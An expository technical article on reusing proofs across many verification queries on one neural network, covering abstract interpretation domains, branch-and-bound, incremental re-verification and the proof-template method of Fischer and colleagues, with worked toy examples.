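# Proof sharing between verification queries on one neural network

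## Verification queries on a fixed network

Neural network verification, a part of formal methods, tries to prove that a trained network's outputs have a desired property for every input in a given set, instead of checking inputs one at a time. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. Researchers most often study robustness, the property that a small change to the input does not change the network's answer. Even slight changes can cause failures. For example, a car's vision system can miss a stop sign that has been slightly defaced (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). Verifiers are compared in an annual competition, which in 2025 drew eight teams and used 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

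Users rarely have just one query for a verifier. A robustness claim about a single image can split into hundreds of nearly identical queries about the same network, and Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that current tools start each one from scratch. Proof sharing is the attempt to reuse work on one query for the others. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) use the term in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* for one particular method, but it fits several.

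### What a query asks

A feed-forward network N with L layers is a composition N = N_L ∘ … ∘ N_1, so each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Layer i computes N_i(x) = max(Ax + b, 0), where A is that layer's weight matrix and b is its vector of constants. Computing Ax + b is the affine step. The maximum with zero is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps the positive entries of the vector and replaces the negative ones with zero. Each entry corresponds to one neuron. An image classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. N_{1:k} denotes the first k layers and N_{k+1:L} denotes the rest.

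A verification query consists of a region I(x) around an input x and a postcondition ψ. The verifier must determine whether the network's output N(z) satisfies ψ for every z in I(x). For local robustness of an image classifier, the region is usually I_ε(x) = {z : ‖x − z‖∞ ≤ ε}, which contains every image that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel, and the postcondition is usually that the predicted class stays the same.

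Elsaleh and colleagues pose the query in the opposite form, as a pair (X, Y), where Y is the set of undesired outputs. SAT means that some input in X produces an output in Y, so a counterexample exists. UNSAT means that no input does, so the network is safe on X. The two forms are equivalent, but "UNSAT" is easy to misread as a failed verification.

### Bounding every output at once

The region contains too many images to run the network on each one, so the verifier uses abstract interpretation, a technique developed in program analysis in the 1970s. It encloses all the images in one simple shape, then computes a new shape, called the abstract state, at each layer from the previous one. Each abstract state contains every value the layer can take, and possibly some it cannot. This guarantee that no possible value is left out is called soundness. If every point in the output shape satisfies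 the postcondition, so does every real output.

The simplest shape is the box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. As an example, a toy network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Its output y is the sum of the two ReLU values, max(z1, 0) + max(z2, 0).

The affine step computes a neuron's lower bound from the lower bounds of inputs with positive weights and the upper bounds of inputs with negative weights. It does the reverse for the upper bound. So z1 lies in [−2, 2], and z2 lies in [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2]. ReLU is non-decreasing, so applying it to the endpoints gives [0, 2] for both neurons. Their sum, y, lies in [0, 4].

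In reality, y never exceeds 2. z1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and z2 only when x2 is −1. The box records each neuron's range separately, so it loses the fact that z1 and z2 depend on the same x2. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always zero, but a box pass over [0, 1] returns [−1, 1].

Zonotopes repair part of this. A zonotope writes the whole vector of neuron values as a + Ae, where a is a centre, A is here a matrix of coefficients, and e is a vector of noise terms that each range over [−1, 1]. Neurons that depend on the same noise term stay tied together. In the toy network x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2, with no precision lost at all. (The x + (−x) network comes out as exactly zero.)

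A ReLU whose input range [l, u] includes both signs has to be approximated. The standard rule, which Albarghouthi derives step by step, scales the incoming expression by λ = u/(u − l), shifts it up by η = u(1 − λ)/2, and adds a new noise term with coefficient η to cover the error. With l = −2 and u = 2, λ and η are both 0.5, and the output becomes y = 1 + e1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4, a range of [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the box's, but the lower bound is looser, since a sum of ReLU values cannot be negative, so neither shape contains the other.

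DeepZ, the verifier in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), propagates zonotopes, which require more storage and arithmetic than boxes. A box needs two numbers per neuron, while a zonotope needs one coefficient per neuron for every noise term, and some ReLUs add noise terms.

Polyhedra are more general still, since they include any region that linear inequalities can describe. The tightest convex shape around a ReLU on [l, u] is a triangle, bounded below by y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z and above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). On [−2, 2] the triangle has area 2, compared with 4 for the zonotope's parallelogram and 8 for the box. However, computing a single bound from a general polyhedron requires solving a linear program, and a network has thousands of neurons to bound.

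*An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019) presents DeepPoly, which gives each neuron a numeric lower bound l, a numeric upper bound u, and two linear bounds, one above and one below, in terms of the previous layer. To find l and u for a new neuron, the verifier takes its linear bounds and replaces each neuron in them with that neuron's own linear bound, going backwards through the network until only inputs remain. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) has a compact account of this back-substitution.

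In the toy case each ReLU value is at most 0.5z + 1, so y ≤ 0.5(z1 + z2) + 2. Substituting the ranges of z1 and z2 here would give an upper bound of 4 again. DeepPoly instead goes back one more step and replaces z1 + z2 with 2x1, so the bound becomes x1 + 2, which is at most 3. With zero as the lower line for each ReLU, the resulting range for y is [0, 3].

DeepPoly is slow because it goes back to the input for every neuron in every layer. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, timed the three shapes on a network for MNIST, the standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. On 750,000 queries, DeepPoly took 8.08 times as long as DeepZ and 9.54 times as long as boxes, and they dropped it from the rest of their evaluation. DeepZ's zonotopes took only a little longer than boxes, which helps explain why so much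 work on proof sharing uses them.

### Unstable neurons, and how splitting removes them

A ReLU neuron is stable on a region if its lower and upper input bounds, l and u, do not straddle zero. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Either way it is linear on the region, so the verifier can treat it exactly. A neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u. Some inputs in the region may then switch it on and others off, and the verifier has to cover both cases with a single convex shape, which also includes the points between them.

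On a ReLU network, DeepPoly over-approximates only at uncertain neurons, as *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) points out. The same is true of zonotopes, because their affine step is exact. Boxes lose precision at both uncertain neurons and affine steps.

The loss compounds from layer to layer. Slack at one layer widens the bounds at the next, and wider bounds straddle zero more often, so more neurons become unstable. According to the survey *SoK* (2020), methods of this kind could not certify any meaningful robustness for networks deeper than about ten layers.

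Such verifiers are therefore incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true property. For a classifier, the final check on a box tests whether the lower bound of the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound of every other score. With two classes and output ranges [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], the second class scores higher for every input in the region, which completes the proof if that class is the correct one. If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the network may have a real counterexample or the bounds may just be loose. In the toy network, the postcondition y < 2.5 is true, but all three shapes fail to prove it.

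A complete verifier settles such cases, given enough time. Most complete verifiers use branch-and-bound. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two subproblems, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so bounding it no longer loses precision. The verifier then recomputes the bounds for each subproblem, discards those where the bounds rule out a violation, and splits the rest further. This produces a search tree, and the search ends when a node yields a concrete counterexample or the bounds rule out a violation at every leaf.

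For the toy query the tree is small:

- With z1 inactive, the first ReLU contributes zero and y is at most 2, so this branch closes at once.
- With z1 active, the upper bound is still 3, and the verifier must split on z2 as well.
- With both active, y = z1 + z2 = 2x1, which is at most 2.
- With z1 active and z2 inactive, y = z1, which is again at most 2.

Three leaves together prove what no single pass could, but the number of leaves can double with every unstable neuron. A network with seven layers of 200 neurons, a common size in this literature, has 1,400 ReLUs, and verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Finding a good tree therefore takes a lot of computation, as does determining which combinations of ReLU phases are impossible.

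### Why queries come in families

The ε-region around an image is one query. Many threats that people actually care about do not fit in one region.

An adversarial patch is a small square in which an attacker may set every pixel to any value. If a 2×2-pixel patch may sit anywhere, the set of images the attacker can produce is the union of one region per position. A single box enclosing that union would be useless because every pixel lies under some patch position, so the box would contain every possible image. The verifier has to treat each position separately, and the image is robust only if every position passes.

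An image of h × w pixels has (h − p + 1)(w − p + 1) positions for a p × p patch. With 2 × 2 patches, a 28 × 28 MNIST image gives 27 × 27 = 729 queries. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 images, and each patch covers all colour channels, so an image gives 31 × 31 = 961 queries. Das and colleagues give 1,024 for CIFAR-10, which is the number of pixels and would include patches that extend past the image edge.

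An image counts as verified only if the verifier succeeds at every patch position, so a verifier that does well on single queries can do noticeably worse on whole images. On one MNIST network, Fischer and colleagues verified 97.0% of the individual patch queries but only 81.0% of the images.

Geometric changes produce families of queries for a different reason. Rotating an image involves interpolating between pixels, so the rotated images form a curved set that a box can't describe exactly. The verifier must first enclose that set, and the enclosure gets looser as the range of angles widens. To keep the enclosure tight, the verifier splits the range into pieces and proves each one separately.

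A standard test allows ±2° of rotation, ±10% of contrast and ±1% of brightness. Cutting each of the three ranges into r parts gives r³ queries, which Das and colleagues list as 64 for r = 4, 216 for r = 6, 512 for r = 8 and 1,000 for r = 10. Fischer and colleagues, who ran the same test earlier, describe splitting only the rotation, but their running times suggest that they split all three ranges. The plain verifier took 3.06 seconds at r = 4 and 38.50 seconds at r = 10, an increase by a factor of almost 13. Splitting only the rotation would raise the number of queries from 4 to 10, a factor of 2.5, while splitting all three ranges would raise it from 64 to 1,000, a factor of nearly 16. With the finer splitting, the share of images that the verifier could prove robust rose from 73% to 95%.

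Other uses also produce families of queries. Verifying robustness against an attacker who may alter a few pixels anywhere in an image can take tens to hundreds of thousands of queries per image. Searching for the largest safe radius around an input takes one query per candidate radius. If a verifier fails on a large region, it may split the region and query each piece. Explanation searches look for a small set of input features that is enough to fix the prediction, and they run one query per candidate set.

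In some of these families the regions nest, so a proof for the larger region also covers the smaller one. The regions of two patches that do not overlap share only the unaltered image x, and with rotations, most of the pieces do not contain even x. In these two cases, the verdict on one query therefore implies nothing about the verdict on its neighbour, however similar the two computations are.

Besides a verdict, an incomplete verifier's finished proof leaves an abstract state for every layer, and a complete verifier's leaves a search tree and a record of which combinations of phases cannot occur. Whether this information is worth reusing depends on how much it contributes to the next query and on the overhead of reusing it. The overhead matters because individual queries often take little time. In experiments by Fischer and colleagues, the plain DeepZ verifier took 2.14 seconds on average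 to get through all 729 patch positions on an MNIST image, or about three milliseconds per query. Reusing an old proof therefore has to take well under three milliseconds, and the verifier spends that time even on queries where reuse fails.

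## Reuse before proof templates

The form of reuse that takes the least computation is the nested case from the previous section, where a proof for a larger region also covers any region inside it, for the same postcondition. It needs no abstract states, only the stored verdict and the limits of the larger region. Testing containment means comparing the lower and upper limits of each input if both regions are boxes, or solving a linear program if they are bounded by general linear inequalities.

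A proof at radius 0.1 around an image also covers radius 0.05, and a counterexample at 0.05 is also a counterexample at 0.1, but a failed proof attempt at 0.1 does not decide either radius. This reuse helps in a search for the largest safe radius around one image, but hardly at all across a test set. The region of radius ε′ around an image x′ lies inside the region of radius ε around x when ‖x − x′‖∞ + ε′ ≤ ε. If the two radii are equal, this condition holds only when the images are identical.

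### One forward pass, many properties

Verifiers can share much more work when the input region stays fixed and the property changes. A pass with boxes or zonotopes uses the postcondition only at the last step, so a verifier can save the output shape and test it against any number of postconditions. For example, the toy network's zonotope range for y, [−1, 3], proves both y < 3.5 and y > −2.

A star set generalizes a zonotope by constraining its noise terms with any list of linear inequalities, instead of having each range over [−1, 1]. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool built on star sets, points out that affine maps and intersections with a half-space are easier to compute on them than on polyhedra. The exact algorithm uses these intersections at unstable neurons. It cuts the star where the neuron's input is zero, keeps both pieces, and applies the right linear function to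 each. It ends with a list of stars whose union is exactly the set of reachable outputs.

Given this list of stars, checking a new linear property takes one linear program per star, which adds the inequalities that describe the bad outputs and tests whether any point remains. Any remaining point is a real counterexample. The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron, so the tool also has an approximate algorithm, which over-approximates the result of each ReLU. Its output set can also be reused for many properties, but cannot be used to refute any of them.

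When a verifier splits the input region, the saved work depends on the property again. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) starts from an algorithm that computes a reachable set, compares it with the required outputs, and splits the region only if the comparison is inconclusive. In the paper's example, a small network has inputs in [−5, 3] and must keep its output in [−2, 12]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 13], which exceeds the upper limit, so the algorithm splits the input region at −1 and gets [2, 10] and [0, 5], which are both within the limits. The saved pieces also prove any other property that permits all outputs from 0 to 10. If the upper limit drops to 9, the verifier has to split the piece [−5, −1] further, because the old property could be proved without a finer split.

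### Verifiers that start from the output

DeepPoly and its relatives work backwards from the quantity that the property concerns, so a finished run does not produce a general-purpose output shape. Queries can still share the bounds at hidden layers. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a recent implementation of this kind of analysis, also called CROWN. Luna puts all the output constraints in one matrix C and adds it to the network as a last layer, so the backward pass bounds Cy instead of the network's output y. For a ten-class classifier, C has nine rows, each giving the correct class's score minus another class's score, and one pass bounds all nine differences.

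That pass needs lower and upper bounds on the input of every unstable neuron, since the linear bounds on a ReLU depend on them. Luna computes these with further backward passes that start at the hidden neurons and don't use C. On a network with seven layers of 200 neurons, up to 1,200 neurons need such bounds (interval arithmetic is already exact for the first layer), while the property has nine rows. Most of the work can therefore be reused for the next property on the same region.

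α-CROWN, the tunable version behind the top two tools in the past two verification competitions, complicates this. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU at an unstable neuron, and α-CROWN chooses α by gradient descent on the final bound. The best choice depends on the property. Take a neuron with input z in [−2, 2] and output h = max(z, 0). To prove h ≥ 0, a slope of 0 is ideal, while a slope of 1 gives only h ≥ −2. To prove h − z ≥ 0, a slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 gives only −2.

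The hidden-layer bounds can be tuned in the same way. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) gives each of them its own optimisation variables, separate from those of the final objective, so the verifier can tighten everything jointly. The resulting bounds are still sound for any other property on the region if they were computed before any splitting, but they may be loose where tight bounds are needed for the new property. Joint tuning also adds a great many variables. By default, the optimiser in auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses for its bounds, keeps hidden-layer bounds fixed and adjusts only the last layer's, according to the library's *Bound Options* documentation. This loses some precision but suits sharing, because the hidden-layer bounds are not tuned to one property.

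Verifiers can reuse less work once branch-and-bound starts. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN handles several output constraints. When any one condition is enough, it bounds them all as a vector and closes a subproblem as soon as one entry is positive. When all the conditions must hold, as in robustness, it puts each condition on the stack of open subproblems separately, and the query passes only when the stack is empty. The hidden-layer bounds from the initial pass can initialise the search, but a query with nine rival classes may still need a separate search for each.

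### Widening a verified region

A region that grows is harder to handle than one that stays fixed, because the old verdict no longer covers all of it. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) addresses this case for automated driving, where a car meets images outside the verified range. The method starts from an old proof for an input domain D_in, with one stored abstract state per layer, S_1 to S_n. The first layer, g_1, maps D_in into S_1, each later layer g_{i+1} maps S_i into S_{i+1}, and S_n lies inside the set of safe outputs.

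Any value in S_2 therefore leads to a safe output, whatever input it came from. If Δ_in is the set of added inputs, the widened domain is safe whenever

g_2(g_1(x)) ∈ S_2 for every x in D_in ∪ Δ_in.

The test involves only two layers, however deep the network is. Repeating the old bounding method will usually fail it, because a larger region produces a larger abstract state. Cheng and Yan instead run an exact solver on the two layers, relying on the old state being loose.

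Their example has three first-layer neurons, n1 = ReLU(x1 − 2x2), n2 = ReLU(−2x1 + x2) and n3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), which feed n4 = ReLU(2n1 + 2n2 − n3). With both inputs in [−1, 1], box analysis bounds n4 by 12. Raising the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1 raises the box bound to 12.4, which exceeds the earlier bound. But n1 and n2 cannot both be large, so the exact maximum is 6.2 and the old proof still applies.

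If the test fails at layer 2, the verifier can build new abstract states S′_1, S′_2 and so on for the widened domain, and stop at the first layer j where g_{j+1} maps all of S′_j into the old S_{j+1}. The proof templates of Fischer and colleagues let the verifier stop early in the same way, but the new region need not be a widened copy of an old one.

Cheng and Yan tried the method on a 1/10-scale car whose network picks a point in a camera image to steer towards. They set D_in to the recorded range of each neuron's values after the convolutional layers, plus a buffer. They widened it when driving on the track produced values outside that range. In four cases, re-verification took 5.27%, 0.72%, 0.16% and 1.34% of the original time. These reductions are large, but the test was narrow, since the verifier handled only the layers after the convolutions. The results are also given only as ratios,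 without absolute times or a measure of how far the domain had grown.

### Following a moving region

In a video stream, the region moves with each frame, so the new region may neither contain the old one nor lie inside it. Wei and Liu keep the final pieces of the split, called branches, from the previous time step and update only the outer limits, because computing reachable sets during repeated splitting took up to 99.4% of the running time in their experiments.

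Write branch i at time t as X_i(t) = {x : A_i(t)x ≤ b_i(t)}. The verifier recomputes its reachable set only if the branch has left its old position, that is, if

max over x in X_i(t) of A_i(t−1)x − b_i(t−1) > 0

for at least one inequality. In the small example, when the input range grows from [−5, 3] to [−6, 3], only the left branch needs new work. This is the free containment case again, applied to the pieces.

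The verifier can also prepare for later movement of a branch by adding an offset Δ to its limits at time t_0 and proving the postcondition for the enlarged branch. A later X_i(t) is then safe if the maximum of A_i(t_0)x − b_i(t_0) − Δ over X_i(t) is at most zero. For example, enlarging [−5, −1] to [−6, 0] gives the output range [0, 12], which still satisfies the postcondition, so the proof also covers a later shift to [−6, −1]. A larger offset allows more movement but loosens the bounds, so the proof may fail for the enlarged branch even if it would have succeeded for the original.

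Wei and Liu's third test needs a Lipschitz constant L, a cap on how fast the network's output can change: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′. Let O be the reachable set from time t_0, let the required outputs satisfy c_jᵀy ≤ d_j for every j, and let Δ_in be the greatest distance from a point of the new branch to the old branch. The new branch is safe if

Δ_in ≤ min over j and over y in O of (d_j − c_jᵀy) / (‖c_j‖L).

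The right-hand side is the smallest slack in the old proof divided by the fastest rate at which that slack can shrink. With L = 2 and a shift of 1, the old range [2, 10] can grow to at most [0, 12]. Cheng and Yan give an equivalent condition for widened domains, which requires the old output set to stay safe after it is expanded by L times the widening distance.

The main experiment ran for 100 time steps with 250 branches, on a four-layer network that predicts human motion from nine inputs. At each step, the limits on one input moved by 0.001. Coverage is the share of randomly sampled inputs that fall in a verified branch.

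| Method | Average time (s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 11.234 | 99.93% |
| Kept branches | 2.439 | 100.0% |
| Kept branches and Lipschitz test | 1.443 | 100.0% |
| Kept branches and enlarged branches | 1.326 | 97.06% |
| All three | 0.954 | 97.01% |

Keeping the branches made verification 4.6 times as fast, and all three methods together made it almost 12 times as fast, with a loss of about three points of coverage. (The 100× in the paper's abstract belongs to a different setting, in which the input region stays fixed and the last layer's weights change.)

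This test was favourable because only one input's limits moved and most branches could stay where they were. On an image that dimmed by 1/256 per step, every pixel's range moved, and the time fell only from 64.0 to 36.9 seconds. Wei and Liu could not use the Lipschitz test or the enlarged branches there, because both need a branch that has already passed and the verifier kept finding violations.

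### One constant for the whole network

A global Lipschitz constant can also replace region-by-region proofs altogether. Suppose a classifier f gives the correct class c the highest score at a test point x. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance r, the vector of scores moves by at most Lr. The difference between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·Lr, because the vector that subtracts one score from another has length √2. The prediction therefore cannot change within any distance below

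r(x) = min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / (√2·L).

This is Wei and Liu's condition with the old region shrunk to a single point. Computing L, for instance by semidefinite programming, is slow but happens only once per network. Each test point then needs one ordinary evaluation and a subtraction. Singh (2022), in the talk *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification*, estimated that a network has roughly 10,000 to 100,000 specifications. At that scale, no other method in this section needs as little computation per query.

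However, the radii are often too small to be useful, because L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and the network is flatter around most test points. In the toy network, L is 2. At the input (−1, 0) the output is 0, so L guarantees y < 2.5 out to a distance of 1.25. The true distance is 2.25, because the output stays at 0 for the first unit, while the calculation uses the maximum slope for the whole distance.

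Estimating L introduces further looseness. A simple upper bound multiplies the largest stretch factors of the layers, as if the directions that successive layers stretch most always lined up. For the network that computes x + (−x), this bound is 2, although the true constant is 0. The overestimate tends to compound with depth, and Wei and Liu found their Lipschitz test less effective on deeper and wider networks.

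The guarantee is even weaker for pixel-wise robustness because the certified radius is a Euclidean distance. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by ε moves it a distance of 28ε. With a score margin of 5 and L = 100, the certified radius is 0.035, which allows a change of about 0.0013 per pixel, or a third of one grey level (0.0039). Training methods that limit L can improve on this, but without them L is often too crude a bound to be useful.

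### Precedents in program verification

Program verification had both exact and partial reuse well before this. Symbolic execution, which explores a program path by path, sends a solver many sets of constraints, and many of them recur. In 2012, Visser, Geldenhuys and Dwyer built Green to cache the answers. Green removes irrelevant constraints from a query, rewrites the rest in a standard form with renamed variables, and looks for that form in a store that persists across runs and programs. Queries on a neural network seldom repeat exactly because each image has different values, so the methods above test for containment instead of equality. Incremental SAT solving keeps partial results. When a SAT solver, which looks for an assignment that makes a logical formula true, reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause that rules out the combination responsible. The clause follows from the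 formula, so it stays valid if the next query only adds constraints but may become invalid if the next query drops one. Cheng and Yan note the same limit in mixed-integer solvers, whose cuts (extra inequalities that speed up the search) stop being valid when the input domain grows. The limit also applies to network verifiers that reuse conflicts.

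## Proof templates at intermediate layers (2021–2022)

Two input regions that barely overlap can still produce nested abstract states a few layers into the network. Fischer and colleagues based a proof-sharing method on this observation. They described it in the preprint *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) and presented a revised version at the conference Computer Aided Verification in 2022. Their templates let an old proof serve many regions, not just one widened region as in Cheng and Yan's method.

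### Patches inside a ball's box

The experiment behind the method compares two kinds of query on the same image, one over the ε-region I_ε(x), or ball, and one over a 2×2 patch. For small ε, the patch region does not fit inside the ball because the patch allows much larger changes to its four pixels.

Fischer and colleagues used an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, trained for robustness and correct on 94% of test images. They picked 1,000 images for which a box verifier could verify the ball around the image. They then sampled two patch positions on each image and counted how often the patch's box lay inside the ball's box at each layer.

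| Share | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a provable ball | 89.74% | 81.40% |
| Patches inside the ball's box at layer 1 | 61.40% | 62.85% |
| Patches inside at layer 2 | 72.85% | 77.05% |
| Patches inside at layer 3 | 77.65% | 82.40% |
| Patches inside at layer 4 | 81.75% | 86.05% |
| Patches inside at layer 5 | 82.70% | 86.60% |

More than three fifths of the patches are inside after a single layer. Comparing how far the ball and a patch can move a neuron's input partly explains this. If a first-layer neuron has weights w_i, the ball can move its input by ε Σ_i |w_i| in either direction, where the sum runs over all 784 pixels. A patch can move it by at most the sum of |w_i| over the four patch pixels. The patch's interval therefore lies inside the ball's whenever those four pixels account for at most a fraction ε of the neuron's total absolute weight.

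On average, four pixels out of 784 carry about 0.5% of a neuron's weight, well below the 10% limit at ε = 0.1, so most neurons should pass easily. But containment requires every neuron in the layer to pass, so one neuron that takes most of its weight from the patched pixels can cause a miss. Doubling ε adds only 1.45 points at layer 1, which suggests that the neurons that cause most misses are far over the limit. A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero on both regions never causes a miss.

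Box arithmetic preserves containment, so if one box lies inside another at layer 1, the boxes computed from them are also nested at every later layer. The containment rate for a fixed set of patches therefore cannot fall with depth, but this does not explain how much it rises.

Fischer and colleagues conjecture two reasons. The first is that abstract states get looser with every layer, and looser still for a larger ε, so the ball's box has more room for the patch's box. This looseness also makes proofs fail. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the share of images with a provable ball by about eight percentage points. The second reason draws on earlier research, which found that the activations of similar images move closer together in Euclidean distance as they pass through the layers, because the network replaces pixel detail with information about the class. Sets of images might behave the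 same way.

The results in the table are consistent with both conjectures. They cover only one small, robustly trained network and one shape, the box, which loses precision at every layer.

### A match between regions that do not nest

Fischer and colleagues call the effect subsumption. The proof for region I_i subsumes the proof for region I_j at layer k if

N_{1:k}(I_j) ⊆ N_{1:k}(I_i),

where N_{1:k}(I) now means the abstract state that the verifier computes for I after k layers.

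For example, suppose a network with inputs x1 and x2 computes h = ReLU(x1 + x2) and g = ReLU(x1 − x2) in its first layer and outputs h − g. The postcondition is h − g > 0. The smallest value of h − g on a box of (h, g) values is the lower bound of h minus the upper bound of g, so the box satisfies the postcondition exactly when h's lower bound exceeds g's upper bound.

Start with the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0.5), where both inputs range over [0.3, 0.7]. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0.6, 1.4], and the difference x1 − x2 lies in [−0.4, 0.4], which ReLU turns into [0, 0.4]. The abstract state after layer 1 is the box

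T = [0.6, 1.4] × [0, 0.4],

and h − g is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on it. That completes the proof for the ball, and it also proves something more general: any input that produces a pair (h, g) in T has a positive output.

The horizontal segment with x1 in [0.2, 0.8] and x2 = 0.5 extends beyond the ball in x1. After layer 1, h lies in [0.7, 1.3] and g in [0, 0.3]. This box is inside T, so the segment is safe and the verifier does not need to compute the output. T can contain this box even though the ball does not contain the segment, because the ball also varies x2, and after layer 1 changes in either input appear as changes in h and g.

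On the vertical segment, where x1 = 0.5 and x2 ranges over [0.5, 1], x1 − x2 is never positive, so g is 0 and h lies in [1, 1.5]. This is a miss because the upper bound of 1.5 exceeds the template's 1.4. The segment is safe, since h − g is at least 1 on it, but T cannot be used to prove this.

### Choosing a set of templates

A template at layer k is an abstract state T for which the verifier has already proved the postcondition, written N_{k+1:L}(T) ⊨ ψ. T can come from an earlier proof, as it did here, but the definition does not require this.

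One template rarely covers every query. In the small network, the boxes [0.3, 0.4] × [0, 0.1] and [2, 2.2] × [1, 1.5] both satisfy the postcondition. The smallest box that contains both is [0.3, 2.2] × [0, 1.5], which violates it because h − g can be as low as −1.2 there. Covering both therefore takes two box templates.

Fischer and colleagues therefore allow a set 𝒯 of at most m templates, and state template generation as an optimisation problem. For queries I_1, …, I_r on the same input x, find the set that maximises

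Σ_{i=1..r} [ N_{1:k}(I_i(x)) ⊆ T for at least one T in 𝒯 ]

subject to N_{k+1:L}(T) ⊨ ψ for every T in 𝒯. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the queries that match. Dividing it by r gives the match rate ρ. Matching a new query is then a separate problem: given its abstract state S at layer k, decide whether some T in 𝒯 contains S.

A larger template contains more queries, but it makes the remaining layers harder to bound. Das and colleagues attribute part of this difficulty to unstable neurons. A neuron that is unstable for a query is also unstable for any template that contains the query, because the template's interval for that neuron contains the query's. A template that covers many queries therefore has all of their unstable neurons, and possibly others, and each one reduces precision when the verifier proves the template.

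Solving this problem exactly is infeasible because even checking the constraint for one candidate is NP-complete. Many templates with complicated shapes would match more queries, but the containment check would take more computation for every query. Fischer and colleagues therefore choose a few templates with a simple shape. The problem can also be defined over a distribution of inputs instead of the single image x, so that the templates can be used for images the verifier has not yet seen.

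### The algorithm

The verifier V_S that handles the queries can differ from the verifier V_T that proves the templates. The algorithm runs as follows for an image x, queries I_1, …, I_r and a chosen layer k.

1. Generate the templates 𝒯 at layer k and prove each one with V_T.
2. For each query I_i, propagate the region through the first k layers with V_S, which gives the abstract state S.
3. Compare S with the templates one at a time. If some template contains S, record the query as proved and go on to the next query.
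4. If no template contains S, continue with V_S from S through layers k+1 to L and check the postcondition on the output.

If the algorithm cannot generate any template, it runs V_S on every query as usual. A match saves the work for the layers after k, and a miss adds the containment checks to the ordinary proof, so the saving depends on how often queries match and how early in the network they do.

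A match proves the postcondition, but a miss does not show that the query is unsafe, or even that its real values leave the template. The containment check uses S, which may include values that no input in the region produces, and a single such value outside the template causes a miss. Matches are therefore more likely when the template is larger and S is tighter.

### Why a match is a proof

Soundness requires that every point z in every template satisfy N_{k+1:L}(z) ⊨ ψ and that V_S be sound. Under these conditions, the algorithm reports a query as proved only if the postcondition holds for every input in the query's region.

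The algorithm can report a query as proved either after a match or after a miss. After a miss, the proof comes from V_S, which is sound by assumption. After a match, S ⊆ T for some template T. Let z be any input in the region I_i(x). Because V_S is sound, the layer-k value N_{1:k}(z) lies in S and therefore in T. By the condition on templates, N(z) = N_{k+1:L}(N_{1:k}(z)) then satisfies ψ.

The argument holds however the templates were generated. The generation procedure can use guesses or crude heuristics, or stop its search early. As long as V_T proves every template that the algorithm stores, these shortcuts can lower the match rate but cannot produce a false proof.

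However, the queries must have the same postcondition. A template that guarantees the class "3" cannot prove a query that requires the class "7". Queries on one image share a class, which is one reason the method suits patches and rotations of a single image.

### Why sharing loses no precision

A faster verifier would be less attractive if it failed on queries that the plain one can prove. Fischer and colleagues show that this cannot happen if V_S meets one condition:

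V_S(V_S(I_i(x), N_{1:k}), N_{k+1:L}) = V_S(I_i(x), N).

Running the verifier to layer k and restarting it from the resulting state must give the same output state as one uninterrupted run.

With templates, V_S can still prove every query it can prove alone. If a query matches a template, the algorithm reports it as proved, so it cannot do worse than V_S. If it matches none, the algorithm checks the postcondition on the left-hand side of the equation, while plain V_S checks it on the right-hand side. The two sides are equal, so the answers are the same.

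Box verifiers and DeepZ meet the condition, because they compute each layer's state from the state of the layer before it. The implementation has to keep the whole state S, though, and not the simplified form it may use for the containment check. In the small network, DeepZ writes the layer-1 state for the ball of radius 0.2 as h = 1 + 0.2e1 + 0.2e2 and g = 0.1 + 0.1e1 − 0.1e2 + 0.1e3. Continuing from these expressions gives h − g ≥ 0.4. If the verifier replaced the zonotope with a box before continuing, the shared noise terms would be lost and the bound would drop to 0.2. (The true minimum is 0.6.)

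DeepPoly fails the condition if the verifier keeps only the lower and upper bounds at layer k. Its backward pass normally continues to the input, and stopping at layer k loosens the bounds, as it did in the toy network. A verifier that tunes its hidden-layer slopes to tighten the final bound, as α-CROWN does, can also fail the condition, because the best slopes in the first k layers depend on the later layers.

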